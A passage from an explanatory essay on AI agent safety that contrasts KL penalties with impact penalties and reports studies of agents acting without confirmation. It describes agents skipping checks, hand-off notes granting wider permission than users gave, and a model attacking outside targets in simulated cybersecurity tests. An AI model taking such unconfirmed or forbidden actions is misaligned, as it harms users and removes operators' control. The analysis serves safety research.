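A user had told the agents to stop asking, which could excuse them on the confirmation tasks but doesn't explain why they also skipped checks that would have bothered nobody. Sonnet skipped these checks in 66 percent of the coding tasks of this type. The effect was about as strong in everyday tasks, even though the chores were all about coding.

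Of the 599 notes that the researchers rated, 93 percent gave wider permission than the user had. Better notes would solve only part of the problem, because the two models still acted unsafely in 10 to 60 percent of runs when they received a transcript of the original conversation instead. These are no longer Anthropic's newest models, and the tasks were simulated, but a developer who tested them only without notes would have seen near-perfect results and had little warning of the problem.

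### Why a KL penalty isn't an impact penalty

Reinforcement learning for language models often includes a term that looks like an impact penalty. The developer subtracts a multiple of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's choices have moved from those of a reference model. The reference is usually a copy of the model from before this stage of training. For a given conversation c, the training objective is

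expected reward − β · Σₐ π(a|c) · ln( π(a|c) / π₀(a|c) )

Here π(a|c) is the probability that the model in training chooses response a, π₀(a|c) is the reference model's probability for the same response, and β is a weight. The term discourages the model from producing odd text that exploits mistakes in the reward.

Like an impact penalty, it subtracts a weighted distance from a baseline. But the baseline is another model's choices, and the formula doesn't include how those choices affect the world.

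Suppose an agent can either delete a folder or ask first, and the reference model deletes it 90 percent of the time. If the trained model deletes it equally often, the divergence is 0, even if the folder holds the only copy of a customer archive. If the trained model learns to ask 90 percent of the time, the divergence is 0.8 × ln 9, or about 1.76. The penalty therefore discourages the model from becoming more careful.

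The KL penalty can help when the reference model is already careful. If the reference model deletes an archive folder once in a thousand times and the trained model deletes it half the time, the KL divergence is about 2.76 nats. But the penalty is for making a choice the reference model rarely makes, not for losing the archive, so it would be the same for an empty folder if the conversation and the probabilities were the same.

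### Flexible habits and fixed penalties

The strongest argument for training is that a trained agent needs no separate model of the world's state when it acts. It can apply what it has learned to a tool that has no dry run, undo or list of possible states, and it can respond to details that a fixed rule would miss. In some of EffectWorld's harder tasks, the user asked the agent to cancel an event and added that there was no need to ask. The untrained Qwen3-4B succeeded in 32 percent of these tasks, while the version trained on correct runs succeeded in all of them.

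Small changes in wording can still matter a lot. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated cybersecurity challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. OpenAI reports that Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. This sensitivity to context helps users who write clear limits, but it also lets a note about a to-do file affect a payment.

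A trained habit also gives an operator no quantity to inspect, whereas AUP shows which auxiliary goals an action would set back and by how much. The operator of a trained model has test scores and whatever the model writes about its reasons. Reading an agent's notes isn't a reliable substitute, since Liang and colleagues found that the breadth of the notes didn't consistently predict unsafe actions.

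A hospital that wants more caution than a games studio can't raise the penalty weight β in a finished model. It can add a confirmation policy, which helped GPT-5.6 Sol considerably, but the model may not follow it every time. Further training can change other behaviors too. *Small agents should know what their tools do* trained Qwen3-4B to decline requests that its tools couldn't serve. The model became better at declining them, but its unconfirmed destructive calls in the unfamiliar shop rose from 24 to 64.
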